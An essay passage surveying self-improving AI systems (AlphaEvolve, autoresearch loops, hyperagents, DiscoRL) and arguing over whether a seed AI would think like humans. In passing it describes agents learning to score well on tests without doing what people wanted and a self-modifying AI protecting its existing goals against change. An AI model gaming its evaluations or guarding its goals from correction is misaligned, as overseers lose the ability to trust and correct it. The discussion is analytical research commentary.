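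Training Gemini involves multiplying very large matrices, which the software has to cut into tiles that suit the chip. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the hardware. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the size that made this operation 23% faster on average than the rule human experts had written, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The work took days. Novikov and colleagues say engineers would have needed several months, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says weeks.

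This is a real but weak feedback loop. Ten such savings in a row would cut training time by about 9.6%, and a shorter training run does not by itself make a model smarter. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that each cycle takes months. They suggest training the next Gemini models on AlphaEvolve's results to feed those results back into the weights.

Google has since used AlphaEvolve more widely, and now applies it to its chips, data centres and model training. This is broader than anything the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The system also found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, in two days instead of months. But Google's engineers connect these improvements to one another, and AlphaEvolve does not initiate work on the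 systems it runs on.

### Agents that run training experiments

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) released a much simpler loop, called autoresearch, in March 2026. It has three main files. A person writes instructions in the first, an AI agent edits the training code in the second, and the third, which the agent may not change, holds the data preparation and the test. The agent changes the training code, trains a small language model for five minutes, keeps the change if the new model predicts unseen text better, and then starts again. The test measures prediction by the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better.

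The training code is only about 630 lines long, but it includes the small model's architecture and learning algorithm, and the agent can change both. Bansal (2026), in *Karpathy's Autoresearch*, reports that agents made 110 changes in 12 hours and improved the model without slowing its training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the loop works because the score is a single clear number and a failed experiment wastes only a few minutes.

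Researchers soon extended the method:

- *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) used it on three different training tasks, including an image classifier. It improved all three starting recipes with no human help during the search, and the agents did not control the scoring.
- *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) trained the agent that proposes the edits by reinforcement learning. It beat human experts on a small language-model task and was still improving after runs of a week.
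- *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) applied the loop to matching recordings of Quran recitation to the text. Starting from a program that did nothing, agents built one that performed about ten times better on new data than a system people had worked on for months. It has replaced that system in a working application.

In Karpathy's loop, the agent improves a different model from the one it runs on. That model, a language model trained for five minutes on one graphics processor, is much too weak to take over the research, so improving it doesn't improve the agent. For the agent to improve itself this way, it would have to work on a model as capable as the one it runs on.

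*Athanor* (2026) describes a team of agents that do post-training research, which means training an existing model further. The agents share a record of past experiments, decide what to try next and submit training jobs. Separate software runs the jobs and measures the results. The agents' research changes a model's weights, although people set up the environment and the measurements.

All training changes a program's weights, so changing them is not new in itself. DeepMind's 2017 game-playing programs learned by playing against themselves, so each better version also gave the next one better practice. They became superhuman at Go and chess, but humans designed the learning algorithm, and it never changed.

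### A learning rule found by search

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) went after the learning algorithm itself, in work published in *Nature*. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its network, and an update rule determines the adjustment. Researchers normally write this rule as an equation. A well-known one, DQN, trains the agent's estimate of future reward towards

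r + γ × (estimated value of the best action in the next state)

where r is the reward it has just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Oh and colleagues replaced the equation with a second neural network. This network reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs what the agent should have done and predicted. It starts out random. Hundreds of agents learn from it at the same time, each in its own game, and the system adjusts the network in ways that would have helped them learn better. The agents also make some predictions with no preassigned meaning, which lets the system discover what is worth predicting.

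The resulting rule is called DiscoRL. The search found one version using 57 Atari games, and that version worked well in two other collections of games that the search had not used. A later version was found using all 103 games in the three collections and was tested on further games, including the dungeon game NetHack. DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing rules on several difficult benchmarks, and it improved when the search used more games and more varied ones.

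*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had already described a rule, found by search, that used its own alternative to estimating future reward. Trained on toy problems, that rule achieved respectable results on Atari games, but the 2025 rule competes with the best rules designed by humans.

People still designed the search, the form of the rule's inputs and outputs, and the games. *GREMLIN* (2026) tries to replace the games with sixteen randomly generated environments, but it is not yet clear whether this can produce a competitive rule. DiscoRL also doesn't search for its own successor. It trains game-playing agents that can't do AI research.

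### What people still decide

Mohamed El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no AI has shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement. He says that experiments produce modest gains that level off after one or two cycles, and that people always define the search space, the measure of success and how the system generates changes.

Self-improving programs have run for many more than one or two cycles. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds and hyperagents for 100, and some of the research loops were still making progress after a week. People wrote the rules that earlier evolutionary programs used to alter code, but in AlphaEvolve a language model proposes the alterations, and a hyperagent can rewrite the procedure for proposing them.

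Hyperagents can write any Python program, so in principle they can search over any computation, but in practice they only try what a fixed language model proposes. The agents in these systems also do more than adjust settings. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) tested a loop in which a language model edits training code with no other guidance, and the model formed hypotheses, tested them and revised its plans.

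El Louadi is right about the measure of success. People chose the score in each of these systems, and choosing a good one can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

The tests are a more serious limit on these programs than the fact that people choose the goal. An AI could start an intelligence explosion while pursuing a goal that people gave it, such as building a better AI. But an agent that solves every task in a benchmark has nothing left to gain from it, and an agent can also learn to score well without doing what people wanted. Open-ended improvement would need tests that get harder as the system gets better and still measure something worth having.

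The results of 2026 are also consistent with the broader claim. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls hyperagents and a similar system "fully open-ended", but Zhang and colleagues, who built hyperagents, write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". They kept the model, tasks and tests fixed, and except in some preliminary experiments, they also kept the method of picking parents fixed.

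### Did the gains compound?

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include cases where people do almost all the work or the gains quickly taper off. He counts Karpathy's loop as a minor example. Yudkowsky's distinction between weak and strong self-improvement is more useful for asking whether gains compound. Karpathy's loop and the search for DiscoRL are weak self-improvement, because the improver stays more or less constant and works on something else. AlphaEvolve is also mostly weak, apart from its small effect on Gemini's training.

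The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents are strong in a narrow sense, because the improved agent makes the next change. The best evidence is a transfer test in *Hyperagents*. The researchers froze improvers that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards, then gave them 50 attempts to produce a better agent for a new task, which was grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The evolved improvers made substantial gains, while the original improver typically made none. Nearly all the benefit came from the part of the program that makes changes, so these agents had become better at improving agents.

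The original improver was easy to beat, though. The original agent scored zero on this task because it got the output format wrong, and the original improver usually failed to fix even that in 50 attempts. Beating it shows that earlier improvements can make later ones easier, but not that each round helps the next enough to keep the process going.

So gains have compounded a little over a limited number of rounds, but nobody has shown them speeding up. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would keep improving in a longer run, and say that its underlying model limits what it can do. To get past that limit, a system would have to improve its underlying model and then let the new model continue the work, which none of these programs has done by itself.

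### Would an engineer recognise the results?

Most of the products look like good human engineering. A programmer would immediately understand the Darwin Gödel Machine's editing tools, and hyperagents produced checklists and decision rules for reviewing papers. *Large Discovery Models* describes the progress of its research loop as human-readable and scientifically reasonable. Karpathy's loop produces ordinary edits to a short Python file, though he jokes on the project page about an imagined future in which the code has "grown beyond human comprehension".

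One of AlphaEvolve's discoveries is short enough to give in full. Google's data centres have to decide which machine should run each new job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. If the job would take 20% of both, the score is −2.4. If it would take 20% of the processor capacity but 80% of the memory, the score is −5.25. The rule therefore avoids machines where the job would use up one resource and leave the other idle. It recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. An engineer might not have thought of this formula, but can easily see why it works.

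Some of AlphaEvolve's results are stranger. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, said one of its circuit designs was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next chips. But the circuit improvement that Novikov and colleagues reported in 2025 only removed unnecessary bits, and other design software found it independently.

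DiscoRL is the furthest from human designs. An engineer would recognise the rule's inputs and outputs but not the rule itself, which is encoded in a neural network, so researchers had to study it from the outside. They found that it predicts events in the fairly near future, such as large rewards and changes in how random the agent's choices will be, which human-designed rules do not predict.

A system's output seems to depend on how it searches. Language models learn to program from human code and often start from a human solution, so their readable improvements are unsurprising. The search that produced DiscoRL adjusted numbers directly, and nothing in it favored results that people would write.

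People also select for designs they understand. To schedule its data centres, Google chose a formula produced by AlphaEvolve over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because the formula performed better, but also because engineers can read it, predict what it will do and fix it when it goes wrong. An AI that improved itself without people would have less reason to keep its designs readable to them.

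## What it means for a mind to be unlike a human one

DiscoRL does the same job as older learning rules, but by a procedure that nobody can read. One person might call it alien and another ordinary, and both could be right. Any system can resemble people in some respects and differ in others, and five respects matter most for a self-improving AI:

1. The algorithm is the procedure that gets from a problem to an answer.
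2. The internal representations are the states that stand for things while the algorithm runs, and the distinctions those states draw.
3. The profile of abilities is the pattern of what the system does well and badly, including the kinds of mistakes it makes.
4. The way of learning is how the system acquired its abilities, and from what material.
5. The motives are what the system tries to bring about.

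How human-like a mind is differs from how capable it is. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" from "human-like" systems. A human-level system is as accurate as people are, while a human-like system gives answers similar to theirs, with similar doubts and mistakes. A program that solves mathematics problems by methods no person uses can be human-level without being human-like.

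### Problem, procedure and hardware

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that fully understanding any information-processing device requires three levels: the problem it solves and why, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the hardware it runs on. His example is a supermarket cash register. At the first level, the register does addition because addition is the operation that meets shoppers' expectations of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are paid for in two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. At the second level, the register needs a way of writing numbers, such as Arabic numerals, and a method, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure on different hardware.

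The algorithm and the internal representations both belong to the level of procedure, and they affect each other. For example, Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10, binary numerals make it easy to see whether it is a power of 2, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult.

A mind's motives are part of the problem it faces, because they determine what counts as a solution. But the task a system is given doesn't fully determine its motives. A cash register has the job of adding but doesn't want anything, and a trained AI may pursue something other than what its designers rewarded.

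A profile of abilities describes behaviour, which Ying and colleagues place closest to the level of the problem, since it shows which answers go with which questions but leaves open how the system finds them. But mistakes are also evidence about the procedure. Marr pointed out that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, and evidence from human perception convinced him that the brain does not use his first algorithm for combining the images from two eyes. Mistakes can also reveal the problem a system was trained to solve. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) traces some of GPT-4's odder errors to its training in text prediction. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, a number that people write less often.

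The three levels have to be applied a second time to learning, because it has its own problem, procedure and hardware. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this for DQN, the game-playing method whose equation appeared earlier. The problem is to choose actions that earn the most reward, and the procedure is the learning algorithm. The trained network uses a second procedure, which nobody wrote, to play the game.

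None of the five respects concerns hardware, so running on silicon does not by itself make a mind unlike ours. The level of detail at which minds are compared matters more. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) treats humanlike intelligence as a region around the human case where a single model of the mind, at a suitable level of abstraction, fits every member. A vague enough model fits almost anything. For example, "considers some options and picks the best" describes a grandmaster, a chess engine and a hiring committee.

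### Four hard cases

| Case | Algorithm | Representations | Profile of abilities | Way of learning | Motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation running 1,000 times faster | Human | Human | Human, apart from speed | Human | Human at first |
| Chess engine that finds a grandmaster's move by search | Unlike | Unlike | One game only | None, if programmed by hand | None in the ordinary sense |
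| LLM that reasons in English | Partly visible in the text | Partly visible in the text | Uneven | Unlike, from human material | Disputed |
| Brain-like learner with a non-human reward | Human | Depends on what it learns | Depends on what it learns | Human | Unlike |

The emulation would experience a year in under nine hours and could finish three years of theoretical research in a little over a day. It would think exactly as the original person does, but it would be superhuman at any task that mainly takes thinking time. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) expects emulations to keep the basic values of the people they came from, though their circumstances may change other values. Those circumstances would be unusual, since one second of an ordinary person's speech would seem to last nearly 17 minutes.

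In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that only very human-like tissue could produce very human-like thought at a useful speed. He grants that any computer could run any computation given unlimited time and memory, but real computers have neither. Marr gives this some support. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer has roughly as many connections as logic gates, so some procedures suit brains better. This could make emulating a brain on a computer slow or expensive, but a working emulation would be no less human.

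A chess engine and a grandmaster may choose the same move by very different methods. The grandmaster recognises the type of position and examines a few promising lines, while a traditional engine works through millions of positions. They can therefore agree on one move and still make different mistakes elsewhere. For example, an engine that searches to a fixed depth can miss a disaster one move further on. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) rejects purely behavioural tests of intelligence because they cannot distinguish between systems that behave alike but use very different procedures. The procedure also affects how a system can improve. A faster computer lets the engine search deeper straight away, but no comparable upgrade is available to a grandmaster.

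An LLM that reasons in English is the hardest to classify. It learned from human text, but it did so by predicting trillions of words, which is not how children learn to speak. Readers can often follow its written steps, but most of the calculation that produces each word never appears in the text. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) that some of this hidden activity may consist of "xeno-representations", distinctions that the model uses but for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers could find such a state, switch it on and measure its effects without being able to say what it stands for. That state would be much stranger than AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula, an idea that people would have missed but can understand once they see it.

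Pierucci and colleagues also give a formal argument. In an idealised network with infinitely many states, the ways of sorting the states into two groups outnumber all finite descriptions, because only the descriptions can all be listed in order. Most of those groupings therefore have no description. The argument is correct but limited, because it applies equally to an idealised brain and doesn't show that any trained network uses a grouping that people cannot describe. The researchers leave that question to experiment.

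An LLM's motives depend on what the agent is. On one view that Pierucci and colleagues discuss, training selects a character, the helpful assistant, whose goals we can describe in roughly human terms. On another, the underlying model is the agent and only plays this character, and its own goals could be "alien or inscrutable".

An LLM learns from human material, but in an unfamiliar way. A brain-like AI could have the opposite combination, learning by the same principles as the brain but with a factory's output as its reward. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who wrote *Foom & Doom 1*, takes the prospect of a brain-like AI with no interest in human welfare very seriously.

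It may be hard to change what a human-like mind finds rewarding and keep everything else the same. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called it a fallacy to describe intelligence apart from an agent's limits, strategies and goals. Human learning depends on curiosity, on watching where other people look, and on wanting to cooperate and imitate. A learner that cared only about factory output might never learn a language. Its designers could presumably give it curiosity without affection, so a mind could still be like ours in some respects and not others, though not in every combination.

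### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against the usual picture of AI progress as a single scale, with narrow AI below us, human-level AI beside us and superintelligence above. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are a huge number of both, and a mind can be good at one task without being good at another. Giving it a single score would require sorting tasks into types and deciding how much each type counts, and any way of doing that is arbitrary.

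Which of two systems scores higher overall can depend on how much each kind of task counts. In a made-up example, system A scores 9 on one kind of task and 3 on another, while system B scores 5 and 6. If both kinds count equally, A averages 6 and B averages 5.5. If the second kind counts twice as much as the first, A averages 5 and B averages about 5.7.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that comparing machines with people doesn't solve the problem of measuring intelligence. The human standard keeps changing, as when chess mastery stopped counting as a peak of intellect once machines achieved it. It also favours what humans happen to do well, such as learning languages, over what we do poorly, such as doing arithmetic quickly or holding many items in working memory. IQ tests don't help either, because scores that correlate with other abilities in people may not do so in machines.

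One account calls typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI's "strange". A strange intelligence combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns we are not used to, and sometimes makes mistakes that few people would make. Familiarity is a matter of degree, so a dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's. A system is outwardly familiar if it acts like us, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. A chess engine is outwardly familiar but inwardly strange when it plays a move a person would play but finds it by a different mechanism.

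Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make an image classifier mislabel it. Critics have taken this as proof that these programs understand nothing, but Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs respond consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider such errors blind spots, like our optical illusions, that do not on their own show a lack of general intelligence.

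The case builds on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses "strict AGI" for an AI whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. Schneider denies that AI has to reach this stage before superintelligence, and warns that anyone who waits for strict AGI may be caught off guard. I think this part of the case is sound.

AI's different architecture explains why its abilities arrive in an unfamiliar order. It gives weaker support to the prediction that people will keep some advantages for as long as that difference lasts, because such an AI could still end up ahead on every task people care about.

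### When one measure is enough

Kelly had earlier made a similar argument and drawn a stronger conclusion, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. He adds that engineering always involves trade-offs, so specialists will outperform a mind that does everything. He expects various new kinds of mind, each better than ours in some ways, rather than an intelligence explosion.

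The computer scientist Ed Felten answered him in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing and hitting, and every major-league centre fielder is better than Felten at all three, so they are all better centre fielders than he is. In the made-up example, if A improved from 9 and 3 to 9 and 7, it would beat B however one weighted the tasks. Having many dimensions therefore makes only some comparisons arbitrary.

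An intelligence explosion doesn't require an AI to be better than humans at everything. Chalmers restates the argument without the word "intelligence". His version needs only one capacity, G, such that a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. His example is programming ability. If people can build a system with δ times their own G, where δ is more than 1, and the proportion holds, each generation has at least δ times as much G as the one before. A hundredfold increase then takes at most log 100 / log δ generations, rounded up, which is 49 if each has 10% more G than the last and 7 if each has twice as much.

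Other abilities matter here only to the extent that they correlate with G, the ability that a self-improving AI amplifies. Programming ability might grow explosively and improve scientific reasoning but not wisdom. Chalmers regards the strength of these correlations as an open question. Test results are mixed. According to *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), one index cannot rank people and AI models together because their strengths are too different. Among models alone, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension accounts for about half the variation in scores. This could be because one underlying ability drives the rest, or only because companies work on every ability at once. An AI that improved at programming could expect to improve at other things without working on them separately only if the first explanation is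 right.

How fast a capability seems to grow also depends on the scale. Growth from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 looks explosive, but on a logarithmic scale it becomes a steady 0, 1, 2, 3. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar point about tests: someone who scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics is not 50% better at it than someone who scores 4. For AI research, the time a system needs to complete a given project is a more useful measure, because an hour is the same length whatever kind of mind does the work.

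### Four readings of the claim that an explosion needs human-like cognition

People who say that a fast intelligence explosion needs human-like cognition may mean that the AI needs any of the following:

1. A brain-like algorithm, which learns or thinks by the principles the human brain uses.
2. Human breadth of ability, enough to do roughly everything a human researcher does, by whatever method.
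3. Human-made training data, meaning a record of what people have written and done.
4. Human-like self-understanding, a model of its own thinking that it can reason about.

Evidence that a mind resembles a human one in one respect is not automatically evidence that it does in another. Today's LLMs learn from human-made data but, as far as anyone knows, don't use the brain's learning algorithm. A system that did learn the way the brain does could in principle learn in a simulated world with no trace of people.

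We can't infer an AI's motives from its need for a brain-like algorithm. Someone can believe that only such an algorithm would take off quickly and still expect the resulting AI to care nothing for us. The belief about takeoff is a strong claim, because it requires every other kind of algorithm to fail or be slow.

An AI could do everything a human researcher does and still have a different profile of abilities, because it could be far better than people at some of those tasks. The view that a seed AI needs this breadth from the start is most plausible if one missing ability can hold back progress in all the others. An obvious candidate is choosing research directions, which Anthropic says people still do better. The main challenge to this view is Chalmers's argument, since breadth might instead result from an explosion in programming ability.

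The claim about training data is more about where a mind comes from than how it works. In the weak version, an AI needs human data only to get started, while in the strong version it continues to need it. DeepMind's self-play programs became superhuman at Go without training on human games, but the rules of Go determine who has won, and research has no equivalent rules for judging success. This reading is also compatible with the first. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that basically any approach to AI can combine imitation with reinforcement learning, so a brain-like AI could learn from human data too.

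Self-understanding is the most ambiguous of the four. People can describe their goals and reasons but have almost no direct knowledge of how their brains work. A seed AI like the one Yudkowsky described would need an engineer's knowledge of how its code produces intelligence, which is more than people have ever known about their own minds. Mitchell's tentative account of intelligence includes a model of oneself that one can run to make predictions, but Kelly's list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind without being self-aware enough to imagine it. Evolution produced intelligence without understanding it, but too slowly to be good evidence about a fast intelligence explosion.

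## The argument that a seed AI would not think like us

It is natural to picture a seed AI as a very fast and tireless person. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both consider this a mistake. They give their reasons across several works, and together these form an argument with four premises:

1. Possible minds vary far more than human minds do.
2. Evolution and deliberate design leave different marks on what they produce. Evolution produced our minds, while engineers would design a seed AI.
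3. Computers favour methods of thinking that brains cannot use.
4. A seed AI that keeps redesigning itself will replace whatever was human in its starting point.

The conclusion is that a seed AI would probably not think like us, and would become less like us as it improved. The variety of possible minds shows only that such an AI could exist. Differences in design and hardware are supposed to make it likely that a seed AI would think differently from us, and self-redesign is supposed to increase the difference.

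In a passage of *Superintelligence* that the blogger Milan reproduces in *General artificial intelligences will be aliens*, Bostrom draws the bolder conclusion that most AIs will be extremely alien. He also expects AIs to start out with very different strengths and weaknesses from ours. He doubts that they would share our feelings, because these are complex adaptations that would take deliberate and expensive effort to recreate in a machine.

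### The space of possible minds

In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) asks readers to imagine a map of all possible minds. Humans fit into a tiny circle in one corner, inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life, and the rest of the map is non-biological minds. Two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia.

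Humans are so alike because a complex organ can spread only if nearly everyone already has the genes it needs. If the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve each depended on a separate gene, and only 20% of people carried each one, just one person in 3,125 (5⁵) would have a complete eye. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the mechanisms of the mind. People differ in the strength of their traits, but they share the same basic design.

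Every powerful intelligence that our ancestors met was human, so people learned to predict other minds by imagining what they would do in the same position. This habit is hard to suppress. Yudkowsky describes a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil in which participants firmly believed that God can be in many places at once, but when they retold stories about God, they described a being in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer with sensors covering the whole earth, and made the same kind of mistake to a lesser degree. The feeling that a seed AI would think like us is therefore weak evidence that it would.

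Yudkowsky's essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* estimates that up to about 2^1,000,000,000,000 different minds could be fully described in a trillion bits. A claim about all minds therefore has at least that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind has some property has at least that many chances to be true.

These chances aren't independent, though. Logic prevents a mind of any design from working out, for every possible program, whether the program will ever stop, so the number of designs makes no difference.

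A more serious problem is that we can't infer which minds people will build from the number of possible minds. Nearly all possible strings of a thousand letters are gibberish, but nearly every page in a library makes sense because writers don't choose letters at random. Engineers don't choose minds at random either, so there could be a vast number of alien designs without anyone being likely to build one.

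Yudkowsky could accept all of this. *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* argues against claiming either that all minds do something or that none do. Anyone who assumes that an AI will be human-like needs to give a reason, and so does Bostrom when he says that most will be alien. Either reason has to come from how people build AIs and how AIs change themselves.

### The marks of evolution and of design

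Evolution accumulates small random changes, and a change usually spreads only if it helps straight away. Yudkowsky concludes that "evolution never refactors its code." Refactoring a program means reorganising it without changing what it does.

Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code. DNA has 64 three-letter codons, but they stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so 43 are redundant. Reassigning a redundant codon to a new amino acid would make new kinds of protein possible. But the codon already appears throughout the genome, so the change would ruin a huge number of existing proteins unless every copy were replaced at the same time. A programmer could do this with a search-and-replace command, whereas evolution would have to wait for all the changes to happen together by chance. Yudkowsky calls coordinated changes impossible for evolution, which is slightly too strong. The mitochondria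 in human cells read a few codons differently from the rest of the cell, though such exceptions are rare.

The same history shaped the mind. Deliberate reasoning came last, on top of much older systems that evolved without it and have had little time to adapt to it. We can think about our own thoughts, but we cannot watch a memory form or decide how our brain allocates its resources. Yudkowsky's seed AI would develop in the opposite order, starting with a crude general intelligence that would help build the more complex parts.

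Designers may still copy the brain, because it is their only example of general intelligence. In 2009 Bostrom thought brain-inspired approaches were the most certain to succeed eventually, since researchers can reverse-engineer the brain piece by piece. But he thought an unnatural or hybrid design might succeed sooner.

Some features that look like human quirks may also be generally useful. Yudkowsky cites the brain area for recognising faces, which seems useless to an early AI. Evidence from brain injuries suggests that it also helps people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise. He warns that designers who simplify the human mind should do so with "a healthy dose of anxiety" that they might leave out something important.

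LLMs raise a bigger difficulty, because nobody designs the way they think. Training only improves results on the current examples and, like evolution, has no foresight. It can adjust billions of weights together, which random mutation cannot do, but it still doesn't follow an engineer's plan. The contrast between evolution and design therefore fits the seed AI that Yudkowsky imagined in 2002 much better than it fits Claude. In 2006 Yudkowsky did consider that researchers might create AI by accumulating algorithms that work, without deeply understanding the combined system. He feared this because they might wrongly believe that the result was friendly.

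LLMs also learn from what people have written. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that current methods must produce AIs with alien motives, because training on so much human content plausibly gives them many human-like representations. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that natural selection could have turned into a goal, but an LLM already has a concept of honesty when developers start to reward honest answers. LLMs also seem to pick up human habits of thought from the text. Antikythera's *Generality* reports that chatbots answering without step-by-step reasoning tend to take the same mental shortcuts as people.

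Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to this kind of objection in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that AIs have learned facts about words like "love" and "friendship" that help predict text, but deny that an AI will therefore steer towards what people mean by those words. They expect it to steer towards something complicated that depends on the balance among many internal forces.

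This is a reasonable reply about goals, since someone can understand kindness without being kind. It is a much weaker reply about thinking, because an AI that uses human concepts already resembles us in its representations, whatever its goals.

### What computers make easy

A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a half-second decision can involve a chain of only about a hundred neural steps. The brain compensates by using an enormous number of neurons at once. A chip that performs a billion steps a second could perform 500 million in the same time. A computer can easily carry out long chains of exact steps that people manage only slowly and with pencil and paper.

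Yudkowsky and Bostrom list several other things that software could do and brains cannot:

- It can make exact copies of itself. Each copy starts out with everything the original knew, while every human child has to learn from the beginning.
- It could share memories and skills directly. People work in groups because nobody can build one bigger person. Six humans have a fair advantage over one human, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees, so a project might put all its hardware into a single mind.
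- It could combine exact programs with intuition. Yudkowsky imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov writing a search program and having its results feed into his feel for the board.
- It could add hardware. By Yudkowsky's figures, human prefrontal capacity grew about sixfold relative to other primates, and the last five million years account for much of this. At one doubling every 18 months, computing power would grow sixfold in 3.9 years.

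Yudkowsky himself warns that an AI might not inherit the strengths of ordinary programs. He argues that an AI is no more a computer program than a person is a cell, and that we don't predict human behaviour by studying amoebas. LLMs support this warning because they run on chips that multiply numbers exactly but still have to learn multiplication from examples.

A shared world may also force different minds towards similar solutions. Octopuses and humans evolved camera-like eyes separately because light behaves the same way for both. Any mind that acts in our world has to deal with objects, causes, other agents and a shortage of time. *Satori Before Singularity* (Shanahan, 2012) suggests a deeper constraint: open-ended creativity may require a very large number of processes that compete and cooperate in parallel, organised in a particular way, with the human brain as one example. A serial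 computer can imitate parallel processes by running each in turn, but this would use up much of its extra speed.

However, similar problems don't always lead to similar procedures. A grandmaster and a chess engine, for example, choose their moves in different ways. Minds that share a world have reason to represent the same things, such as solid objects, but they have more freedom in how they reason about them. The next section describes experiments on how far this holds in existing AI systems.

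People could copy a brain emulation as well as an AI, so copying doesn't depend on an unfamiliar way of thinking. A thousand copies of one person would make a strange society even though each thought exactly like the original. The advantages of software are therefore a better reason to expect AIs to live and work together differently from us than to expect each one to think differently.

### What repeated redesign removes

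Evolution gave people some tastes that no longer serve them well. Yudkowsky jokes that if we could edit our own source code, we would eat "Hershey's lettuce bars" and turn down our boredom when doing our taxes. A seed AI could make changes like these to itself at any time. As a simple illustration, suppose each redesign replaces a random tenth of its remaining human features. After 22 redesigns, less than 10% of the original human features would be left, because 0.9²² is about 0.098.

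Omohundro (2007) expects self-improving systems to converge on an architecture from the mathematician John von Neumann's work on microeconomics, in which a rational agent gives each possible outcome a utility and picks the action with the highest expected utility. A standard argument for convergence is that inconsistent preferences lose an agent money. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with, but less money. If it can rewrite itself, it has a reason to make its preferences consistent.

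Omohundro's claim is in tension with the idea that AIs could differ from one another more than people differ from petunias. If all self-improving AIs converged, they would resemble one another in a way that economists can already describe. But the resemblance might be very abstract, since two agents could both maximise expected utility using different algorithms and concepts. Real agents also have limited computing power, so they would have to take shortcuts, and they might not all take the same ones.

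The random replacement in the illustration is unrealistic, because a self-modifying AI can decide what to keep. Yudkowsky says he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because at present he doesn't want people to die. An AI would likewise judge a change to its goals by the goals it already has. The Gödel machine follows the same rule. If an AI protected a quarter of its human features and lost a tenth of the unprotected ones in each round, the share left after n rounds would be

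0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9ⁿ

which never falls below a quarter. An AI that wanted people to understand it might also keep a human-like style of reasoning and accept the loss of efficiency.

An AI that redesigns itself is therefore more likely to replace a human-like algorithm than human-like motives. This is reassuring only if the AI starts with good motives, since it would have just as much reason to protect bad ones. It could also change its goals by accident. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might avoid this by combining creative design with formal proof, though he doesn't work out how.

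In the usual development loop of 2026, companies can train each new model on human text again, so human concepts don't simply fade from one model to the next, even when an AI designs the new model. The argument from repeated redesign will apply fully only once AIs build successors that make little use of human text.

### Why a human balance of abilities would not last

Yudkowsky thinks that AI below the human level and AI above it could both exist for a long time, but that "human-equivalent" AI could not. He calls it a chimera, meaning both a mythical creature and an awkward hybrid.

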